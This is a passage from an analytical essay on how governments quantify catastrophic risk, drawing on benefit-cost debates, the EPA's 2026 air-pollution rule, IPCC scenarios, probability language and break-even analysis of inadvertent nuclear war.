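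The government abandoned the dam in 1981, and the analysis helped make the case against it. The Yavapai therefore kept their land partly through a procedure that misrepresented why they wanted it. Espeland and Stevens do not claim that commensuration always hurts the weak, since it can also bring people into a decision that would otherwise have ignored them.

Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, attacked benefit-cost analysis more directly in *Priceless* (2004). To value an avoided death, analysts usually find out what people will pay, or accept, for a small change in risk. If people will pay an average of $100 each to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 people will pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. Many of these figures come from the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that these workers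 at least took the job and received the money, whereas a child who breathes a factory's pollution did neither. They also object to pricing nature by asking people what they would pay to protect it, because people may answer as citizens who think a species ought to survive rather than as shoppers. They argue, too, that effects without a price tend to count for nothing in the final comparison.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who led OIRA from 2009 to 2012, defends the practice. He points out that the $10 million is a value for reducing small risks, not an offer to someone in exchange for being killed. A government also has to trade money against risk whether or not it names a price. If one regulation costs $2 million for each death it avoids and another costs $50 million, moving money from the second to the first would save more lives, but an agency that refuses to compare them may never notice.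 Sunstein also thinks numbers protect the public from favouritism and panic, because without them agencies tend to act on whatever danger is in the news or matters to a well-organised group.

The history of leaded petrol gives each side some support. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead. The EPA then calculated that the benefits of a much stricter limit, mainly to health, far exceeded the cost to refiners, and in 1985 it cut the permitted amount by about 90%. In this case quantification drew attention to a harm that the government had been inclined to neglect. But Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey later argued that a cost-benefit test would probably have blocked the first restrictions in the 1970s, when nobody could yet put reliable figures on the health effects. The reductions in lead that followed those restrictions provided much of the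 evidence for the EPA's later analysis.

Governments cannot learn about human extinction in this way, but the conventional price gives them a starting point. A measure that lowers the annual probability of extinction by 1 in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. At $10 million per death, that is worth $80 billion. But the $10 million figure came from people who expected their families and their country to outlive them, so it doesn't measure what preventing the loss of everyone at once would be worth. Anyone who adds a figure for that has to get it from a moral theory.

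### Adopting the measure as a goal

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a further danger, which he calls value capture. A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts to reason with the number instead. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the steps. In another of Nguyen's examples, applicants to American law schools once had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, but many now aim for the school with the highest ranking. Numbers are tempting because they are clear and let people compare themselves with others, but whoever designed the measure has then chosen the goal for everyone who adopts it.

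Value capture is a different problem from giving a number too much weight. A guest who picks the wrong hotel because the price was given as a number still wants what she wanted before, and may regret her choice when she arrives. A captured applicant gets the school she wants and has no regrets. A dean who cares only about teaching but manipulates the rankings to protect his school's income is not captured. Chang and colleagues did not test for value capture. Their restaurant experiment came closest, and in it, putting an attribute in numbers did not make people say it mattered more to them.

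Research institutes and charities that work on catastrophic risk could be vulnerable to this. A foundation might begin with a general concern for humanity, adopt "reduce the probability of extinction" as a convenient summary, and then turn down a project to prevent famine because it hardly changes that probability. The step counter influences its owner more strongly in one respect, because it gives her a new score every day. Nobody can measure whether a grant changed the probability of extinction, so the foundation may find it easier to remember what it originally cared about. The lack of measurement also makes it easier for the foundation to believe whatever it likes about its progress.

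### Values inside the definition of existential risk

An official may unknowingly adopt someone else's values if they are built into the definition of a risk. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, accuse the study of existential risk of causing this. The field's most influential definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, covers human extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for "desirable future development". In his account, that potential includes technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest achievable economic productivity and control over nature. A world in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

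Cremer and Kemp trace this definition to three beliefs. Transhumanists think it is valuable for people to become, or give way to, technologically enhanced beings. Total utilitarians want the greatest sum of well-being, including that of people who would not otherwise exist. Strong longtermists think that effects on the distant future can outweigh effects on people alive today. Few people are likely to hold all three beliefs. In one survey, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted even consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular belief may be true, but they think it is risky to base policy for all of humanity on such an unusual combination.

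How researchers define existential risk can change what an official does with their estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction this century and a 4% chance that technological progress permanently stops while people live on. She reports a 5% existential risk. An official who takes this to mean extinction will think extinction is five times as likely as she does. If he asks how to reduce the 5%, she may advise faster technological development, even if this makes extinction more likely. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly make the same mistake with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, reporting it as the chance of extinction.

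Ord has tried to avoid imposing a view of the good future. He defines existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential without specifying what that potential is, and proposes that people first make the world safe and then spend a long time deciding together what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, though they concede that almost everyone would agree about some outcomes, including extinction. They therefore recommend studying the probability of catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having. The US statute on global catastrophic risk already partly does this by counting only extinction as existential.

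### Expected value and lists of threats

Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers use these probabilities. Bostrom argued that if there is even a 1% chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, then lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives. On those inputs, the reduction is worth

10⁵⁴ × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives

The assumed population accounts for almost all of this result. The conclusion would hold even if the probability were wrong by a factor of a trillion. Philosophers compare such reasoning to Pascal's mugging, a story in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. The victim thinks he is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers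 should ignore threats below a minimum standard of plausibility. They admit that some philosophers defend taking even minuscule probabilities into account, and that further theoretical work might resolve the problem.

Defenders usually answer that the main threats, such as advanced AI, are likely enough to deserve attention even without counting such enormous populations. Cremer and Kemp think this answer avoids the general question, but it still supports many of the practical conclusions if the probabilities are sound. In the earlier comparison with flood defences, the pandemic programme saved an expected 250 lives a year, all of them people alive today.

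Cremer and Kemp also object to assessing threats one at a time. Researchers often list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp say this favours speculative threats, because people can imagine a complete story about AI that nobody can yet rule out, while climate scientists have data that constrain their stories. It also misses disasters with several causes. Suppose governments cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The spraying might do little harm by itself, but if a war stopped it for several years, the warming it had masked would return rapidly. Suppose also that such a war has a 10% chance of happening this century, and that the world would survive the war but the sudden warming would then have a 50% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The combined risk is 5%, yet an analyst who assessed the spraying and the war separately might list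 neither.

Climate scientists and disaster planners deal with this by studying the hazard itself, how exposed and vulnerable societies are to it, and the effects of their responses. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to ask how much a given process increases the overall likelihood of extinction, and by what routes. This is a better question, but the answer still involves a likelihood, which is harder to estimate than the risk from a single hazard. Their argument supports changing what researchers assess more than abandoning probabilities.

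### What a probability of extinction leaves out

A probability of extinction does not reflect harms that fall short of extinction. Suppose a policy halves the annual probability of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, but raises the annual probability of a famine that would kill a billion people from 1% to 1.1%. In a population of 8 billion, it prevents 400,000 expected deaths a year from extinction and adds a million from famine. An official who sees only the extinction figure will approve the policy, but one who counts all expected deaths among people now alive will reject it. If she also counts the 10¹⁶ future people in one of the lower estimates that Cremer and Kemp cite, she will approve it by an enormous margin. More accurate probabilities would not help her decide which of these people to count.

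Measures to reduce the risk may also be harmful. Bostrom has suggested that some future technologies might be so easy to misuse that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent disaster. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use such arguments to seize emergency powers, as they have done with lesser threats. If an official compared surveillance with a ban on the technology only by the probability of extinction under each, the comparison would leave out this danger.

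The figure also doesn't show who bears the risk. Extinction would kill everyone, but most global catastrophes would hit some people much harder than others. A food shortage after a large eruption might raise prices in rich countries and cause mass starvation in poor ones. Defenders of benefit-cost analysis can reasonably reply that analysts can report the deaths by region or income beside the total. The experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that analysts should give this breakdown in numbers, because readers might give too little weight to a sentence about the poor next to a numerical total.

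Consent is harder to report as a number. A laboratory experiment and a hazardous job might each cause one expected death a year, but the workers chose the job, while the experiment's potential victims abroad have probably never heard of it. An analyst could survey the public and report that 30% accept the risk, but that would not mean the other 70% had consented.

Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking and to approve major policies. They expect citizens to be more cautious than experts, and note that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action. But most of the evidence they cite comes from national democracies, where voters can still accept a risk that falls mainly on foreigners. A global assembly would deal with that problem, but it could not include people who have not yet been born.

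## What happens when no number is supplied?

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two air pollutants that can shorten people's lives. The agency said its past figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", but it kept estimating the cost of its rules to industry in dollars. Researchers know far more about the harm from these pollutants than about any unprecedented catastrophe, so if estimates for air pollution are too uncertain to publish, hardly any estimate for a global catastrophe would pass the same test.

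### The EPA's turbine rule

The EPA explained its decision in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on new gas turbines. Power plants and pipelines use these turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides, some of which turn into ozone and fine particles in the air. In late 2024, under President Biden, the EPA proposed requiring selective catalytic reduction, a system that uses ammonia to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, for most medium-sized and large turbines in regular use. The final rule requires it only for large turbines in heavy use. According to *Greens take EPA to court over new gas plant standards* (Reilly, 2026), the proposal would have cut emissions by almost 2,700 tons in 2032, whereas the final rule will cut them by up to about 300. For the years before 2032, the EPA's own tables allow for slightly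 higher emissions than under the previous rule, from 2006.

Press reports and legal filings disagree about how much the 2024 proposal was worth. Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, gives health benefits of up to $670 million, while the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and three other groups give a range of $107 million to $505 million. Both come from EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), but the groups use net figures. Catalytic reduction lets some ammonia escape, which forms fine particles of its own, and it makes turbines slightly less efficient, so they emit more carbon dioxide. The totals below cover 2025 to 2032, discounted at 2%:

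| Effect of the 2024 proposal | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Less ozone and fine particles from nitrogen oxides | $200 million | $670 million |
| More fine particles from ammonia | −$76 million | −$160 million |
| More carbon dioxide | −$13 million | −$13 million |
| Net benefit | $111 million | $497 million |

Rounding probably explains the remaining differences from the groups' figures. The EPA also expressed the benefits in the first row as $27 million to $92 million a year.

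To get these figures, the EPA multiplied the tons of pollution avoided by an average benefit per ton. It had no such average for turbines, so it used the one for industrial boilers. In 2026 it objected to this method because the harm from a ton of pollution depends on the weather, the chemistry of the local air and how many people live nearby. It added that the effects of low concentrations are harder to establish, and this matters more as the air gets cleaner. It is considering whether to count benefits separately where the air already meets the national standards.

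These are reasonable concerns, but the agency also complained that it had historically given "point estimates instead of just ranges", which is a poor description of its 2024 analysis. That analysis gave a low and a high estimate, each based on different health studies. The EPA also repeated the calculation with averages for power plants ($150 million to $750 million) and for oil and gas transmission ($180 million to $620 million), and warned readers to treat its annual figures as rough magnitudes. It also reported a comparison of the benefit-per-ton method with detailed air-quality modelling. For fine particles, the shortcut came within 30% of the detailed result in four policy scenarios and within 60% in a fifth. It was less accurate for nitrogen oxides, but still came within a factor of two on nitrates, the particles they form. The comparison covered only a few scenarios and did not address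 uncertainty in the health studies.

### Why not a range?

The EPA did not explain why it published no range of health benefits in 2026, although the same document gave a range for the savings to industry. The final rule relaxes the limit for one new type of large, efficient turbine, and the agency did not know how many would be built. It assumed two to four every five years, and calculated that the whole rule would save industry between $34 million and $87 million at a 3% discount rate. It also lacked data on the cost of better combustion controls for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of catalytic reduction, which it thought was probably too high.

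Anyone can make an equally rough estimate of the health effects by applying the values per ton implied by the 2024 analysis to the emissions expected under the final rule. If companies build two of the efficient turbines every five years, the health benefits up to 2032 are $1 million to $28 million before discounting. If they build four, the rule does $24 million to $57 million of harm. Readers would have learned from even this crude range that the rule might make people's health slightly better or slightly worse. The range is not directly comparable with the savings to industry, because the EPA counted 30 years of fuel savings for each efficient turbine but gave emissions only up to 2032.

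The missing values also affected a choice between two pollutants. The EPA cited cost and the extra ammonia as reasons for not requiring catalytic reduction on more turbines. The Environmental Defense Fund and the other groups objected that one cannot tell from tonnages alone which pollutant does more harm. By their count, the final rule would result in 178 fewer tons of ammonia in 2032 than the proposal, but 2,363 more tons of nitrogen oxides. At the 2024 values, that much ammonia would do $20 million to $41 million of harm, and the nitrogen oxides $60 million to $204 million. The 2024 values are uncertain, but only a large error in them would reverse the comparison.

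### Defenders, critics and the courts

EPA spokeswoman Brigit Hirsch denied that the agency was ignoring people's health. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", she wrote in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings*. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* that the law does not require the agency to weigh costs and benefits in any particular way. Some of its rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health benefits without pricing them. But he added that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to monetise both costs and benefits.

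Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* makes a related point in the agency's defence: the EPA can still regulate without weighing industry's costs against monetised health benefits. That comparison comes from presidential orders, whereas Congress, in the Clean Air Act, told the agency to set limits on air pollution without it. In June 2026, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington refused the EPA's request to strike down its own 2024 limit on fine particles, as Shepardson and Volcovici reported in *U.S. court rejects EPA bid to ease regulations for coal-fired power plants*. The EPA had argued that it should have considered costs when setting the limit.

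Some critics share the agency's worry about its old figures. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) accepts that past practice tended to exaggerate the benefits, but rejects removing them from the comparison. Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, argues that even a range as wide as $500 million to $1 billion is more useful than no information, and that leaving the benefits out encourages a false belief that they are zero. She cites the 2024 limit on fine particles, for which the EPA expected costs of about $590 million in 2032 and benefits of over $22 billion. Even if the benefit estimate were thirty times too high, the benefits would still exceed the costs. She also doubts that the new policy will be temporary, because the agency has lost much of the staff and money it would need to improve its methods.

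Six health and environmental groups sued over the turbine rule on 16 March 2026. According to NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*, they object to the weak limits and to the EPA's refusal to calculate health benefits. The same day, some of them asked the EPA to reconsider, saying it had changed its method without giving the public a chance to comment. Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026) reports that the oil and gas industry has challenged the rule too. The EPA published technical corrections in July, but no ruling had been reported by early October 2026.

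### Does every choice imply a probability?

A regulator who gives no figure still has to choose, and some economists think her choice commits her to a probability. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, takes this argument from Milton Friedman, who held that economists may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. For example, New Yorkers who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow still take the train to work, so they presumably think the chance is negligible.

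The Dutch book argument aims to show that a rational person must also make her probabilities consistent. Suppose a minister is willing to sell two tickets. One costs 30 pence and pays £1 if a pandemic starts this decade, and the other costs 60 pence and pays £1 if none does. A gambler who buys both spends 90 pence and collects £1 whatever happens. If her prices added up to more than £1 and she were willing to buy at them, the gambler could profit by selling her both tickets. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the prices add up to exactly £1, just as the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to 1.

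The minister could also refuse to bet. Phillips-Robins accepts that it is natural to refuse bets on outlandish events, but says governments cannot do the same with policy. Doing nothing about pandemics is itself a choice, and society will suffer if it is the wrong one. Likewise, CERN's physicists declined to give odds of disaster, but somebody still had to decide whether to switch on the collider.

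This reply shows that officials cannot avoid choosing, but a choice is usually compatible with many probabilities. Suppose a vaccine stockpile costs $100 million a year and would prevent $100 billion of damage in a certain pandemic. A government that cares only about expected costs should buy the stockpile if the annual probability of the pandemic is above 0.1%. If it refuses, an observer can infer that it puts the probability below 0.1%, but not whether it has in mind 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 billion. The government might even put the probability at 1% and refuse because it doubts that the vaccine would work or expects its successor to take the blame.

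Some combinations of choices do not fit any probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if they thought black less likely. Yet they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought black more likely than red. They prefer known odds, and no single probability for black explains both choices. Friedman's claim therefore does not accurately describe how people behave, though it may still be good advice.

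Phillips-Robins goes further than Friedman and calls deep uncertainty "an incoherent concept in practical policymaking". Among the opponents he considers, John Maynard Keynes thought there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some events, such as a European war, and the economists John Kay and Mervyn King say that people can discuss catastrophes only by telling stories. The philosopher Jon Elster remarks that a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asks who would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the biases that distort probabilities also distort rules of thumb, so officials should try to make better estimates. This is a good answer to the complaint that people estimate badly, but it is less convincing against Elster, because there is hardly any evidence that could improve the estimate in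 his example.

The argument is more useful for comparing decisions than for inferring a probability from any one of them. Suppose the health ministry buys the stockpile, which is worth its cost only if the annual probability of the pandemic is above 0.1%. The research ministry rejects a laboratory safety programme that would prevent the same pandemic and is worth its cost at any probability above 0.01%. If both ministries care only about expected costs, at least one of them is wrong, and they can see this without agreeing on a probability.

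The same reasoning suggests that some of the EPA's critics overstated their case. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's method of valuing risks to life, told the Associated Press that the agency was using a value of zero for the lives it expected to save. By choosing weaker limits, the agency acted as if the health benefits it gave up were worth less than the lower costs and other advantages it gained, but their value could still have been above zero. Without a published figure, though, outsiders cannot easily check whether the tradeoff was reasonable.

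As Ackerman and Heinzerling complained, effects without a price tend to be counted as zero in the cost-benefit total. In 2022, some of the models behind the US government's estimate of the damage from carbon emissions excluded extreme warming, and Phillips-Robins could find no public regulatory analysis that tried to put a value on preventing pandemics. The Supreme Court has also let agencies round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances.

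### The climate scenarios of 2001

Climate scientists argued in 2001 about what readers do when experts give them several possible futures without saying how likely each is. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios for future greenhouse gas emissions. They made different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, and the authors deliberately gave them no probabilities. In 2001 the panel combined its scenarios with climate models and projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 degrees between 1990 and 2100.

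The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that a policymaker needs to know whether 5.8 degrees is about as likely as 3 degrees or far less likely. He argued that if experts did not supply probabilities, users would make up their own, and most would do it worse than the experts.

A simplified example shows how easily they could go wrong. Suppose low, medium and high emissions would cause 2, 3 and 4 degrees of warming in a climate of average sensitivity. A less sensitive climate multiplies these figures by 0.7 and a more sensitive one by 1.45. The nine combinations range from 1.4 to 5.8 degrees, like the panel's projection. Two readers who both think they are being neutral can still disagree about the chance of more than 3.5 degrees. One sees only the range, treats every temperature in it as equally likely, and concludes that the chance is 52%. The other treats the nine combinations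 as equally likely and concludes that it is 33%, because only three exceed 3.5 degrees.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal two months later. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on social and political choices that nobody can observe repeatedly. A scenario explores what would follow from certain assumptions. In their view, attaching a probability to it would disguise ignorance as expert opinion and discourage people from considering the whole range of scenarios.

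Grübler and Nakicenovic's stronger point is that people can react to a forecast of their own behaviour. A government that reads of a 60% chance of high emissions may respond by cutting them. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme later called this reflexive uncertainty. Volcanologists do not have to deal with it. However, a forecaster can partly avoid the problem by giving a probability that assumes governments adopt no new policies. Their first point also assumes that probabilities must be frequencies, which Schneider did not accept.

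Schneider's prediction came true within months. In July 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the panel's scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% probability that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9 degrees. They were specialists and stated their assumption openly. Many later users were less careful with RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway that modellers introduced around 2011. Researchers and journalists often called it "business as usual", as if it would happen without new policies, although its designers had meant it as the high end of the range. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this usage misleading in *Nature* in 2020. By then, cheap renewable energy had made such high emissions much less plausible.

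The panel still assigns no probabilities to its scenarios. Its 2021 report noted the debate over the highest pathways but did not assess how likely they were. Other researchers have supplied probabilities. In 2017 Adrian Raftery and colleagues used statistical models of population, income and carbon intensity to forecast a median warming of 3.2 degrees by 2100, with a 5% chance of staying below 2 degrees. In 2023 the EPA adopted probabilistic projections of population, economic growth and emissions, based partly on surveys of experts, to estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. It applied that estimate to the carbon dioxide in its 2024 turbine analysis. According to KIOS, the agency under President Trump has declined to calculate the climate benefits in its proposal to relax vehicle standards.

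Schneider was therefore right that people still reason with probabilities when experts withhold them. It is harder to say whether the experts' probabilities would have been better. In 2001 few experts expected solar power to become as cheap as it did, so they might well have overestimated the probability of high emissions.

### What people understand by "likely"

An adviser who does not want to give a number can use words such as "likely" or "a serious possibility", but readers may not understand them as the adviser intended. In 1951, the historian Sherman Kent was helping to run the CIA's office for intelligence estimates when it told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked him what this meant, he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled,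 because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Sherman Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds of an attack they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed fixed meanings, such as about 93% for "almost certain" and about 75% for "probable", but many analysts resisted. He called them poets and himself a mathematician. The US intelligence agencies now use a similar scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%.

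Even when a report publishes a scale defining its probability terms, readers may ignore it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "very unlikely" as less than 10%, but the volunteers generally gave figures closer to 50%, even when they could consult these definitions. Their answers were closer to the intended meaning when each sentence included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and colleagues confirmed both results in 2014 with samples from 24 countries in 17 languages.

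This tendency could be especially serious for catastrophes. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% exaggerates the danger, and one who takes "very likely" to mean 65% understates it. The usual scales also have no words for differences among rare events. The climate panel's scale uses "exceptionally unlikely" for everything below 1%, including a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in 2 billion chance. For an event that would kill everyone on Earth, the first chance means 40 million expected deaths and the second means 4.

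### Do numbers mislead the people who use them?

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) found that rounding numerical forecasts into wider categories, such as those in the intelligence agencies' scale, made them less accurate on average. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, rounded each to the middle of its category, and compared the accuracy of the original and rounded versions. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Analysts who prefer words often object that a figure such as 37% is more precise than anyone's knowledge of world politics allows, but if the extra detail had been meaningless, rounding would have done no harm.

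The loss can be large even when the rounding looks modest. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of many events a 6% chance. The agencies call anything from 5% to 20% "very unlikely", so rounding to the midpoint of that range turns her 6% into 12.5%. Her average Brier score worsens by about 7%, from 0.056 to 0.061. But the study's questions usually had answers within a year or so, and forecasters could learn from their results. The study does not show that anyone can tell a 1 in 10,000 risk of a global catastrophe from a 1 in 20,000 risk.

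In an earlier set of experiments, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions, such as whether to support a hostage rescue. Participants who read assessments with numerical probabilities were less willing to approve risky action, and more willing to wait for further information, than those who read similar assessments in words. Critics of quantification had feared the opposite, that officials who see a number would become overconfident and act rashly.

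The numbers had a worse effect on people who had to produce them. When the researchers asked national security professionals to estimate probabilities, those who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the effect was worst among the least accurate. Giving officials numbers could therefore help an agency even if asking untrained staff to produce them would hurt it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser think training might correct the problem, and the Good Judgment Project's experience with short courses supports this view.

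### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials may also withhold a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people to see whether this fear is justified. Participants read a statistic on a subject such as unemployment, migration or the number of tigers in India. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal warning that it might be somewhat higher or lower. The last experiment took place on the BBC News website, where readers saw different versions of a real story about unemployment.

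People noticed the uncertainty in both forms. A numerical range barely reduced their trust in the figure or its source. The verbal warning reduced trust more, though still not by much, possibly because readers can see from a range how far wrong the figure might be but have to imagine it when the warning is vague. These results suggest that low and high estimates were a better way for the EPA to avoid false precision than silence or a general statement about uncertainty.

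The experiments were about present facts that statisticians had measured, and most of the ranges were fairly narrow. Readers might react differently to a forecast of something that has never happened, or to a range as wide as the one for accidental nuclear war.

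## When does the decision depend on the number?

Some decisions are the same whatever the probability of catastrophe. In his 2020 reply to Beard and colleagues, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute summarises, Baum argued that quantifying a risk is important only when it affects a decision. If an action would reduce the risk and has no downside, it is worth taking however small the risk is. For example, two nuclear powers that could correct a fault in their warning software at no cost should do so without first estimating how likely the fault is to start a war.

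Hardly any measure is free, so few decisions are as easy as this one. But an official who knows the cost of a measure can ask how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify it. She may find that every plausible probability is well above that level, or well below it.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a catastrophe has an annual probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C a year and removes a share r of the probability. Without the measure the expected loss is pL a year, and with it (1 − r)pL. The measure therefore saves rpL a year, which exceeds its cost if

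p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The official only needs to know whether p is above or below it.

The formula assumes that society is risk-neutral, so a 1% chance of losing $100 trillion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 trillion. Most people would pay more than that to avoid the gamble, which lowers the break-even probability. The formula also assumes that the catastrophe has a single known size, that the costs and benefits fall in the same year, and that the measure has no other effects.

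A measure that passes this test is better than doing nothing, but the same money might do more good elsewhere. The official can compare two measures against the same catastrophe without knowing p, because p multiplies the benefits of both. She still needs probabilities to compare measures against different catastrophes.

### An example from nuclear war

Rowe and Beard cite a range of 0.001% to 7% a year for the chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The range comes from *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013). It covers only inadvertent war, in which leaders launch missiles because they wrongly believe they are under attack, and excludes accidental launches that no leader ordered.

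Barrett and colleagues built a fault tree around the American warning system. When one type of sensor reports a possible missile, officers hold a conference to check the report. If a second type of sensor confirms it, they hold another to assess the threat. They brief the president only if they remain highly confident. The president may then have minutes to decide whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983, officers held 43 to 255 initial conferences a year, but never more than two threat assessments. The researchers assumed that these rates still applied and that the Russian system worked much the same way. They estimated the annual probability of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0 to 6%, with 2% the most likely.

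The researchers had the least evidence about what a leader would do. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed the Russians, and their leader did not launch. For events that had never happened, the researchers started by treating every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then applied Bayes' theorem to the cases on record. With one false alarm and no launch, this method gives an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch at the next such alarm.

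A computer drew 10,000 sets of inputs from the ranges. In the main version of the model, where leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, the middle 90% of results ran from 0.02% to 7% a year, with a mean of 2% and a median of 0.9%. In the other version, where leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the middle 90% ran from 0.001% to 5%, with a mean of 1% and a median of 0.3%. Rowe and Beard cite a range that combines the bottom of one of these ranges with the top of the other.

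For illustration, suppose that such a war would cause a loss of $100 trillion and that a measure removes 1% of its probability. Then rL is $1 trillion, and the decision depends on the measure's cost:

| Cost per year | Break-even probability per year | Compared with the range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.0005% | Below it | Adopt |
| $10 billion | 1% | Inside it | Depends on the estimate |
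| $100 billion | 10% | Above it | Reject |

The $5 million measure passes and the $100 billion measure fails, and narrowing the range would change neither result. Barrett and colleagues also give a reason to doubt a probability as high as 10%. They assumed that the two countries' systems had been in place for 37 years without causing a war, which would be unlikely if the annual probability were above about 8%.

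For the $10 billion measure, the official needs the mean. In the main version of the model, the measure saves an expected $20 billion a year and is clearly worth its cost. If leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, the measure just breaks even. An official who used the main version's median of 0.9% would mistakenly reject it.

The same test shows when doubts like Narayanan and Kapoor's about AI risk estimates should affect a decision. These doubts are a serious problem for an expensive measure whose break-even probability falls within the range of disputed estimates, but they matter much less for a cheap measure, as long as the sceptics agree that the risk is above some very low level.

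### How much would the measure help?

An error in r, the share of the risk that a measure removes, matters as much as an error in the probability p. If the $5 million measure removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, its break-even probability rises to 0.005%, which is inside the range.

Barrett and colleagues used their model to estimate the effects of two measures. Each country could keep its missile submarines farther from the other's coast, which would give leaders more time to find out whether a warning was false. Or it could lower its forces' level of alert half the time, without letting the other side know when. The table gives the median annual probability of inadvertent war:

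| Measure | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

In the model, moving both countries' submarines reduces the risk more than having both lower their alert, whichever assumption about leaders is right. But the sizes of the reductions depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. They treated a launch on a false alarm as impossible while a country's alert was lowered, so lowering it half the time had to remove about half of that country's share of the risk.

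The measures could also create new dangers. A country might exploit the belief that its submarines were far away to launch a surprise attack. If one side learned to detect when the other's alert was low, it might be tempted to strike first. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted further analysis of the measures' effects on other risks, including deliberate war, before anyone recommended either one.

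Even a very small side effect could reverse the decision about the $5 million measure. If the annual probability of inadvertent war is 0.001%, reducing that probability by 1% of its value prevents one war in 10 million years. The measure would do more harm than good if it raised the annual probability of deliberate war by more than 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a military reform that precisely. The measure is therefore a safe choice only if there is good reason to think it does not make deliberate war more likely.

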